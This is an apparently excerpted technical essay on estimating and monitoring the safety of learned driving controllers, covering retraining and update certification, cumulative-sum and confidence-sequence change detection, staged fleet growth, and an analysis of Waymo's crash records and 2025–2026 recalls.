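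A retrained policy usually fails on some demands that the old one handled, so its failures are rarely a subset of the old ones. The chance of improvement also depends on how good the old policy was. If it failed on one demand in a hundred, most sensible retraining will help. If it failed on one in a billion, retraining can remove very few failures and could add many, so a single value of φ for both cases is hard to defend. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues themselves point out that companies also update cars to improve performance, which gives no reason to expect better safety.

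A company could try to estimate φ from its own history of updates. If 20 earlier updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods gives a probability of 21/22, or 95%, that the next one will be no worse either. But to know this about the earlier updates in terms of deaths, the company would need hundreds of millions of miles on each version. It could count disengagements or minor collisions instead, but the history would then support a claim only about those events.

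### A policy that keeps learning

A policy that learns after every demand becomes a new version each time, so no version handles more than one demand. Its pfd is then a sequence of values, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, which can be summarised in at least three ways. The current pfd is the latest value, the lifetime average is the mean of all values so far, and the worst pfd is the highest value.

A controller's current, lifetime average and worst pfd can differ widely. Suppose a warehouse robot has handled 1,000 demands a day for 100 days. Its pfd was 1 in a million on every day but one, when it learned from mislabelled data and failed on 1 demand in 100 until engineers restored the previous version. Its current pfd is 1 in a million, its lifetime average is 101 in a million, and its worst is 10,000 in a million. It would have failed about ten times on the bad day, and probably not at all on the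 others.

A failure-free record puts an upper limit on the average pfd at a given confidence level, even when the pfd varies between demands. The probability of getting through n independent demands without a failure is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the pfd on demand i. For a given average, this product is largest when the pfds are all equal, so the classical formula still holds. After 30,000 demands without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that the average pfd over those demands was at most 1 in 10,000.

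The same record is only weak evidence about the current pfd. A policy might handle 29,000 demands perfectly and then learn something that raises its pfd to 1 in 1,000. It would still have a 37% chance of completing the last 1,000 demands in the record without a failure. To infer the current pfd from the average, an assessor has to assume something about the learning. If learning never makes the policy worse, the current pfd cannot exceed the average, but this assumption is the no-worse belief again, with φ at 100% for every step.

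A passenger starting a trip needs the current pfd. An insurer pricing next year's accidents needs the average of next year's pfds, weighted by how many demands each version will handle. A regulator who wants every car to meet some standard at all times needs a limit on the worst pfd of any version. The lifetime average describes harm already done and is a poor substitute for any of these, because a long safe period can keep it low even when the current version is dangerous.

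A safety claim about the future of a controller that keeps learning has to cover versions that do not exist yet. If learning is unrestricted, no operating record can support such a claim, so it has to rest on something that limits how learning can change the controller.

### Freezing, batches and limits on each update

The most restrictive choice is to freeze the policy. Every mile then counts towards the same pfd, and the methods for a constant policy apply as long as the environment stays the same. However, known faults stay in service. Suppose the frozen version crashes once per million miles, and an update that would halve the rate is ready. If the fleet drives 3 million miles while the company tests the update, the delay leads to about 1.5 additional crashes.

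Releasing updates in batches reduces the testing needed. If each approval takes 30,000 failure-free demands, approving 20 changes one at a time takes 600,000, while approving them in two batches of ten takes 60,000. Testing a batch also covers the combination of changes that will be in use, since changes that work alone may interfere with one another. But a batch of nine repairs and one new fault may have a lower pfd than the old version and pass. When a batch fails, developers also have to work out which change was responsible.

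Testing is only part of the case for a batch of changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the argument for changing an autonomous system into claims about the changes, their implementation and deployment, and the infrastructure for making them. The last two matter because the tested version's probability of failure on demand is irrelevant if the cars receive a different version.

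The third option lets the policy change often but requires evidence that each change is an improvement. The most efficient test runs both versions on the same demands and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives an exact lower bound for this comparison. Let d be the probability that the versions differ on a random demand, and q the share of those differences that favour the new version. The improvement in the pfd is then

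μ = (2q − 1) · d

The bound comes from putting lower confidence limits on q and d into this formula, and it gives no guarantee if the limit on q is one half or less.

Suppose two versions differ on 40 of 100,000 simulated demands, and the new one is right on 30 of them. The estimated improvement is 200 in a million. At 97.5% confidence, the lower limits are about 270 in a million for d, the rate at which the versions differ, and 0.56 for q, the share of those differences where the new version is right. The certified improvement is therefore about 35 in a million. If the new version had been right on 25 of the 40, the estimated improvement would still be positive, but the method would certify no improvement.

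Requiring proof of each improvement therefore means rejecting many good updates. In *SGM*'s tests on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, the changed system was on average 2.35 percentage points more accurate over 25 paired runs, but the lower confidence bound on that gain was −79.66 points. Bounds of this type allow for the largest difference a run could show, and 25 runs are too few to rule it out. With 30 runs, the bound was still −66.12 points.

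Changes in rare failures are even harder to detect. Two versions that each fail on about one demand in a million will probably give the same result on all of 100,000 demands. To show with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than one demand in a million, a developer needs about 3 million demands without a regression. Running that many may be feasible in simulation, where the result depends on the simulator, but it is hardly feasible on the road after every learning step.

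The chance of passing a harmful update also grows over a series of updates. If 20 updates are all slightly harmful and each has a 2.5% chance of passing its test, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. A developer can divide the permitted error among the updates, but each test then has to be longer. If the developer reuses one set of test demands for every update, later updates may be tuned to that set, in which case the bound no longer applies to them.

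A confidence limit on each change doesn't necessarily give a limit for the whole system. *LiSA* (2026) describes a safety system that adapts by storing lessons in memory and scoring each one with a lower confidence bound. A lesson that was right in 90 cases out of 100 scores higher than one right in 9 out of 10, because more evidence supports it. But the scores also influence which lessons the system uses, and so which evidence it collects next. The paper therefore presents its results as support for the separate parts of the method and claims no guarantee for the whole adaptive system.

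Small permitted increases in the pfd accumulate in the same way. If a company accepts any weekly update that raises the pfd by no more than 1 in a million, the pfd could rise by 52 in a million within a year without any update breaking the rule. The company can prevent this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with last week's. The reference should be the version with the longest operating record, because it is the only one whose pfd the company knows well.

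## Noticing that an estimate no longer holds

Some harmful updates pass their tests, and changes in roads and weather don't go through tests, so an operator also has to watch for a rising failure rate in service. If a fleet normally crashes once per million miles, two crashes within 100,000 miles may mean that the rate has risen or may be bad luck, and the operator has to wait for more crashes to find out which.

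### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a fleet normally has λ₀ failures per mile, and the operator wants to notice if the rate rises to ρ times that. Under the Poisson model, a record of k failures in n miles is

ρ^k · e^(−(ρ − 1)λ₀n)

times as likely at the higher rate as at the normal one. The logarithm of this ratio goes up by ln ρ with each failure and down by (ρ − 1)λ₀ with each mile.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses these amounts to keep a running score. The score starts at zero and never goes below it, and the test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, a long good record would push the score far down, and it would then take more new failures to raise an alarm.

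At the normal rate, the score falls on average and stays near zero. After the rise, failures come at a rate of ρλ₀ per mile, so the score climbs on average by

I = ρλ₀ · ln ρ − (ρ − 1)λ₀ = λ₀(ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1)

per mile. This is the information per mile, and it equals the relative entropy between the new and old rates. The average delay before the alarm is therefore roughly

delay ≈ h / I

With a normal rate of one failure per million miles and an alarm threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, a test for a tenfold rise adds 2.3 to the score for each failure and subtracts 9 for each million miles. If the rate does rise tenfold, the information is 23 − 9, or 14, per million miles, so the alarm comes after about 0.5 million miles and five failures. A test for a doubling adds only 0.69 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each million miles. If the rate doubles, the information is 0.39 per million miles,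 so the alarm comes after about 18 million miles and 36 failures.

The table converts these delays to time for two fleets that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The smaller fleet is Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars, which cover 60,000 miles a day.

| Rise in the failure rate | Miles to the alarm | Failures by then | 100 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.5 million | 5 | 8 days | 4 hours |
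| Doubling | 18 million | 36 | 298 days | 6 days |
| 50% | 64 million | 96 | 1,064 days | 21 days |

A change shows up sooner in a larger fleet, but it takes just as many failures to detect. That number depends on the threshold and the size of the rise, not on how rare the failures are. If deaths started at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, detecting a doubling would still take about 36 deaths over 1.6 billion miles. The large fleet would take 18 months to drive that far, and the small one 75 years.

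The formula is approximate. An exact calculation gives 16 million miles and 32 failures for the doubling, and agrees with the table for the tenfold rise.

### False alarms and the normal rate

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), a threshold of h gives an average of at least e^h observations before a false alarm. If each mile is an observation, a threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average of only 1,000 miles. That bound is far too pessimistic here, since solving the equations for this example gives an average of about 330 million miles for the tenfold test and 4 billion for the doubling test. With a threshold of ln 100, the doubling test would detect a real doubling in 12 million miles instead of 18 million, but it would raise a false alarm every 390 million miles on average.

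A better algorithm would not help much. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that CUSUM has essentially the shortest worst-case delay of any test with the same rate of false alarms. The proofs assume that the operator knows the failure rates before and after the change, but in practice nobody knows how large the rise will be. A test designed for a doubling would detect a tenfold rise after about 1.2 million miles and 12 failures, more than twice the delay of a test designed for a tenfold rise.

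An error in the normal rate can do more damage. In *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020) applied CUSUM to calls arriving at a French insurer's call centre. They warn that leaving a seasonal change out of the expected rate can set off the alarm or hide a real change. In the doubling test, the score climbs whenever the true rate is more than 1.44 times the assumed one. If a fleet averages 1 crash per million miles over the year but 1.5 in winter, the test will tend towards a false alarm every winter.

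Laub and colleagues replace the constant λ₀ with the rate expected at that time of day and week. They had enough data to learn the pattern, since most days brought between 1,000 and 1,500 calls. For a fleet that crashes once per million miles, it might take years to collect enough data to learn seasonal patterns. Flaws common to the whole fleet cause another kind of misleading alarm, because a single storm can produce five crashes in a day.

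### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An operator may also want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary 95% confidence bound does not do this if the operator recalculates it every day, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard bound with a permitted error rate of 10%. The actual error rate was about 10% when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded that when they rechecked it as data arrived.

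Their test instead uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability.

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled data.
2. During deployment, update a lower bound on the average error rate so far, taken from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 5 percentage points.

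If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most a chosen δ, however often the operator checks. The guarantee holds even if conditions keep drifting, as long as outcomes are independent.

Because this version of the test tracks the average since deployment, a long good record slows it down. Suppose a car has driven 10 million miles at one failure per million, its rate then rises tenfold, and the operator has set the limit at two per million. The average would take another 1.25 million miles to reach the limit, even if the operator knew every rate exactly. After 100 million good miles, it would take 12.5 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, at intervals averaging at least 1/δ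 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that is still longer when the model's average loss rises by less.

All these tests compare the controller's outputs with labels, meaning the correct answers. Nobody has to review a crash to know it is a failure, but for most other demands someone has to work out later what the controller should have done, as in Salako and Muhammad's procedure for safety monitors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test accepts labels that arrive late or for only some demands, but late labels delay the alarm. Reviewers who label only some demands should pick them at random, because labelling only suspicious demands would give the error rate for those demands and not for all of them.

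Labelling works well for common errors. By the CUSUM reasoning, it takes about 50 labelled demands to notice a detector's error rate rising from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. It takes about 500,000 to notice a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, because the detector handles almost all of those demands correctly, and correct answers give the operator very little information.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels needed by having a second model label the remaining demands. They use the true labels to correct that model's bias, as Badithela and colleagues did with simulated robot trials. In one test, they gradually added noise to the images given to a classifier and provided 1 labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The average error rate passed the limit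 at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test.

When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that began to receive harder questions, the detection delay was about 220 steps instead of 250. These reductions are modest. The image test also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a monitor that could take a fleet off the road.

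### Changes in the inputs

An operator can use a shift detector to compare recent inputs, such as camera images, with those in the reference data. The detector needs no labels and can react before anything goes wrong.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue against raising an alarm at every such change, because many changes do no harm. They fed distorted pictures of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, and tested whether its error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although to a human eye it was arguably the mildest distortion. In a similar experiment with photographs of objects, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A shift detector could have raised an alarm in all these cases.

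The failure rate can also rise while the inputs look almost the same, as when a software update changes which demands fail or a new traffic rule changes the correct response to the same scene. Even when the inputs do change, the change that affects the failure rate may be very small. If low-sun demands cause every failure and rise from 1 in 100,000 demands to 1 in 10,000, the pfd rises tenfold, but more than 99.9% of the images still come from the same conditions as before. An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. The earlier limits on how far a shift can move the pfd apply only if someone can also say how much each type of demand has grown.

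Detectors are more useful when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous. In the importance-sampling example, 1 in 10,000 demands had a pedestrian against a low sun, and the policy failed on 1 in 100 of those. If such demands became ten times as common, an operator counting failures would notice after about 500,000 demands. An operator counting low-sun demands would notice after about 5,000 and could recalculate the pfd at once. This method would not reveal a rise in a condition that nobody was counting.

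### Model uncertainty and near misses

Many learned controllers also produce a measure of confidence in each output. If a network is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the operator can estimate its error rate by subtracting its average confidence from 100%. But confidence may stop matching accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which is when the operator needs the estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitors without labels depend on assumptions about this relationship that are hard to verify. When they replaced the second model with the classifier's own confidence, still corrected with true labels, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

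Internal signals can carry far more information than crashes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up. It estimates that a set of 33 measurements provides about 3.5 units of information per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a score would reach ln 1000 in about two tokens, whereas the tenfold test for crashes gains only 14 units in a million miles. The estimate rests on a simplified statistical model, and the two-token delay is a theoretical minimum.

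Near misses can reveal a change sooner than crashes because they are more common. If a fleet has one near miss per 10,000 miles, it takes about 180,000 miles to notice that the rate has doubled, or three days of driving for a hundred cars. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, uses near misses, along with tests and field data, as part of the evidence for confidence in a safety claim.

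Near misses predict crashes only if the two rise and fall together. Suppose a car has 0.9 crashes per million miles from other cars cutting in and 0.1 from pedestrians it never detects. Nearly all its near misses also come from cars cutting in. If an update raises the pedestrian figure to 1.1, the crash rate doubles, but the near-miss count may not change, because the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian it doesn't detect. The count can also rise just because the car has become more cautious and brakes more often.

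There is little evidence on how indicators such as disengagements relate to accidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this relationship a major concern that researchers still have to work out. Published ratios of disengagements to accidents range from 12.5 to 178, which suggests that the relationship is not simple.

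### Staged deployment

An operator may not notice a dangerous change until several people have been hurt, so it makes sense to limit how much driving a change can affect. Suppose the failure rate rises tenfold, to 10 crashes per million miles, and the operator needs a day after the alarm to stop its cars. Both fleets in the table would have about five crashes before the alarm. During the extra day, the fleet of 5,000 cars would have about 30 more crashes, and the fleet of 100 would have fewer than one.

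Starting small also guards against a mistaken safety analysis. Strigini (2025) considers an analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the true figure could then be 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000. If engineers can use a weaker backup argument to show that the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000 even with the main analysis wrong, the overall chance drops to about 1 in 100,000. Operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, lowers it further.

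Bishop and colleagues take up Strigini's suggestion of making claims only about the next stretch of operation, which they call the confidence horizon, and use it to decide how fast a fleet may grow. Let P be the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let x be the chance that it would still have completed the record so far without a mishap. The chance of completing k times as much operation again without a mishap is then at least the smallest value, over all x, of

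[P + (1 − P) · x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst value of x is 0.69. A system that bad has a good chance of surviving the test and only a 16% chance of surviving the next five periods. The formula gives 94%, the value Bishop and colleagues report.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner than a fleet of constant size. If new cars enter service at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and a horizon of k times the mileage so far will last √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed so far. The table gives the prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap.

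| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time with steady growth, as a multiple of past time | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 93% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% |

In the last row, nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior. In the first row, operation raises confidence from 50% to 95%, but that confidence covers only a short time ahead.

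In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles at a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. With k at 5, the horizon is ten years if the fleet stays at five, but falls to about ten months once the expansion starts. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A company can use such calculations to choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react to new evidence.

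A belief in zero faults may be reasonable for a simple safety monitor on an industrial site. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace it with a belief that accidents are too rare to matter over the period considered. If an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident, k is 3. The cars can then drive up to three times the distance already driven without an accident. One test car could drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, and the nine could continue for another 4.3 months. Treating the accident rate as zero works for about the first hundred vehicle-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month, because even at one accident in 100 million kilometres, the chance of an accident over that distance is only about 1%.

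Under this method, a single accident removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider that appropriate early on, when an accident would be very surprising in a car that met its target. The method no longer works later, when even a good fleet will have accidents.

The method also assumes that the pfd stays the same throughout the record and the period of the claim. The vehicle and the way people use it must not change, and future demands must resemble past ones, so a summer's driving does not support a claim about winter. If a fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap, P is 90% and k is 5, the method gives a 94% chance of no mishap in the next 5 million miles. But if an update on the first day raises the rate to one mishap per million miles, the chance is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Bishop and colleagues accept that for cars under rapid development the model applies only for the short periods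 between upgrades. A company can keep using its record after an upgrade if it can show that the new version is no less safe, which requires the kind of argument about improvement described in the previous section.

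## What driverless taxi crash records support

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest record of operating a learned controller on public roads without a human driver. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data hub. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars would have taken more than twelve years to drive that far.

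### Waymo's own figures

The hub compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The table gives the rates for injury crashes.

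| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on graphs, but they can be recalculated from the crash rates. The cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 1,024. If chance variation in Waymo's count were the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction would be 79% to 85%. For serious crashes, the rates imply 3, compared with a prediction of 58, and the interval under the same assumption would be 85% to 99%.

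Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its mileage may be nearly enough. Based on the insurance study described below, human drivers on similar roads were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six. Fatal crashes count as serious, so Waymo probably had three at most. By the Poisson bound, it must have had no more than one to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate.

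### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark combines state records of police-reported crashes with estimates of how far people drive. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because its own rate also counts vehicles. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the United States has 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the crash rate would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

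Waymo then adjusts for location, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It weights the human crash rate in each small map square by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is the sum over conditions from the earlier sections, with map squares as the conditions. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

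The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo in effect divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo applies no correction to airbag crashes or serious injuries. If some of those also go unreported, the benchmark understates the human rate, and the comparison understates Waymo's reduction.

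### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. To decide which to remove, they read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police.

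Waymo's driverless taxis had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same regions and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

That interval does not cover uncertainty in the researchers' judgement about how to classify the crashes, and that uncertainty could affect the rate far more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 incidents that counted as crashes on public roads. Teoh and colleagues classed 25 of them as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as too minor. To be cautious, they included the 39 in their rate along with the 25. The rate would have been 0.5 crashes per million miles with only the 25, and 7.4 with all 372. The higher figure is nearly twice the human rate, but the human rate includes only crashes reported to police.

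In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the difference as 4%, while the study it describes gives 3%. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which are compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate there is well below its benchmark.

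Both comparisons of injury crashes favour Waymo partly because some of its cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. In the insurers' study, the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 6 were recorded as more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%.

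The two studies differ most in their estimates of how dangerous human driving is in San Francisco. The table compares their injury crash rates for human drivers, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | Insurers' study |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

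The insurers' and Waymo's figures agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. Much of the gap probably arises because the insurers' study covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's choice is closer to its operational profile, but its overall result depends heavily on that choice, because San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles driven and 59% of the crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Using the insurers' figure for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 71%.

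The data on human drivers also have problems. Recorded human mileage around Phoenix fell by 18% in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage. None of these problems is nearly large enough to reverse the result.

### One rate for many versions, cities and years

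The rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an average over every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, and that studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. It publishes its mileage by place but not by software version, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for any one version.

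Crash records support rough comparisons between periods. An example on Waymo's hub uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total to June 2026 is about 80, which leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. If the rate were constant, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 1,000. So Waymo's cars have probably improved, and the pooled rate of 0.29 overstates the recent versions' crash rate. The insurers' study also shows a fall, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in ten.

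The most recent period is harder to interpret. Waymo's published totals through December 2025 show 170.7 million miles driven and 544 injury crashes avoided, or 3.2 avoided per million miles. Subtracting these from the June 2026 totals gives 3.0 avoided per million miles for the first half of 2026. The small decline could mean that the cars drove slightly worse, or that they drove more in places where people crash less.

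A bad software release would barely change the cumulative figures. Waymo drove about 13 million miles a month in the second half of 2025. If one release had doubled the injury crash rate for two months, it would have caused about 17 extra injury crashes, and the reduction reported in June 2026 would have been 80% instead of 82%.

The average also depends on how much Waymo drives in each city. If Waymo moved all its driving to Los Angeles, the average would fall from 82% to 65%, even if the software and every city's rates stayed the same. The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison, so its crash record doesn't support any claim about how safely its cars drive on freeways.

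### Stopped school buses

In August 2025 Waymo finished a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

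Side effects like this make an old record unreliable after an update. The feature had caused no such problem before, and a change in a different part of the software triggered it.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known event to 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and they found the cause. Corrected software reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

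The crash rate could not have revealed the fault, because there were no crashes. Even if the release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, a cumulative-sum test set as in the previous section would have needed about 27 million miles to raise an alarm, about as far as the fleet drove in the two months before the fix. The fault showed up instead in a count of a specific event. NHTSA opened its own investigation in October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

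The correction may not have been enough. Austin's school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after a fix Waymo had announced, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

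### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and a spike in requests created a backlog, according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management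 failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Normally, a car that stops and asks for help is behaving safely, and its request hardly delays another car's. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once, so their failures were no longer independent. A record of millions of ordinary miles contains no information about such simultaneous failures, however safe the individual cars are. The crash rate would not have shown them afterwards either, because Waymo's hub counts a collision with a stalled car but not a blocked junction or a delayed ambulance.

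### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, and that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. This reduces exposure to the dangerous demand without changing how the policy handles it. The headline crash comparison did not reveal this risk, since it covers five areas that do not include San Antonio and nobody was in the car.

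The freeway problem took longer to control. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began updating the software in mid-June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

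Twelve of these thirteen events happened on two days. Cars that run the same policy tend to fail in clusters when they meet the same conditions, so a month without an event is weak evidence that a fix has worked. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the United States.

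None of the autumn events caused a collision, and Waymo's filing on the spring events mentions none. The published crash rates leave out freeways, so they would not have included a collision if one had occurred. To estimate a probability of failure on demand, an assessor would also need to know how many construction zones the cars passed correctly, which the filing does not give.

Only one of these faults was discovered through a crash. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed a software update for this fault in November. A single crash hardly changes a rate based on hundreds of millions of miles, so the fault could only be found by investigating that crash.

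### Waymo's case and its critics'

Waymo's published comparisons show large reductions in crashes in all five areas and at every severity they cover, and an independent study reached a similar result by a different method. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles do not explain the gap.

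Stopping the service to look for faults could also lead to more injury crashes. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars had about 300 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark predicts. Many of those crashes would presumably have happened if people had driven the same miles, whereas the school bus fault caused no collisions.

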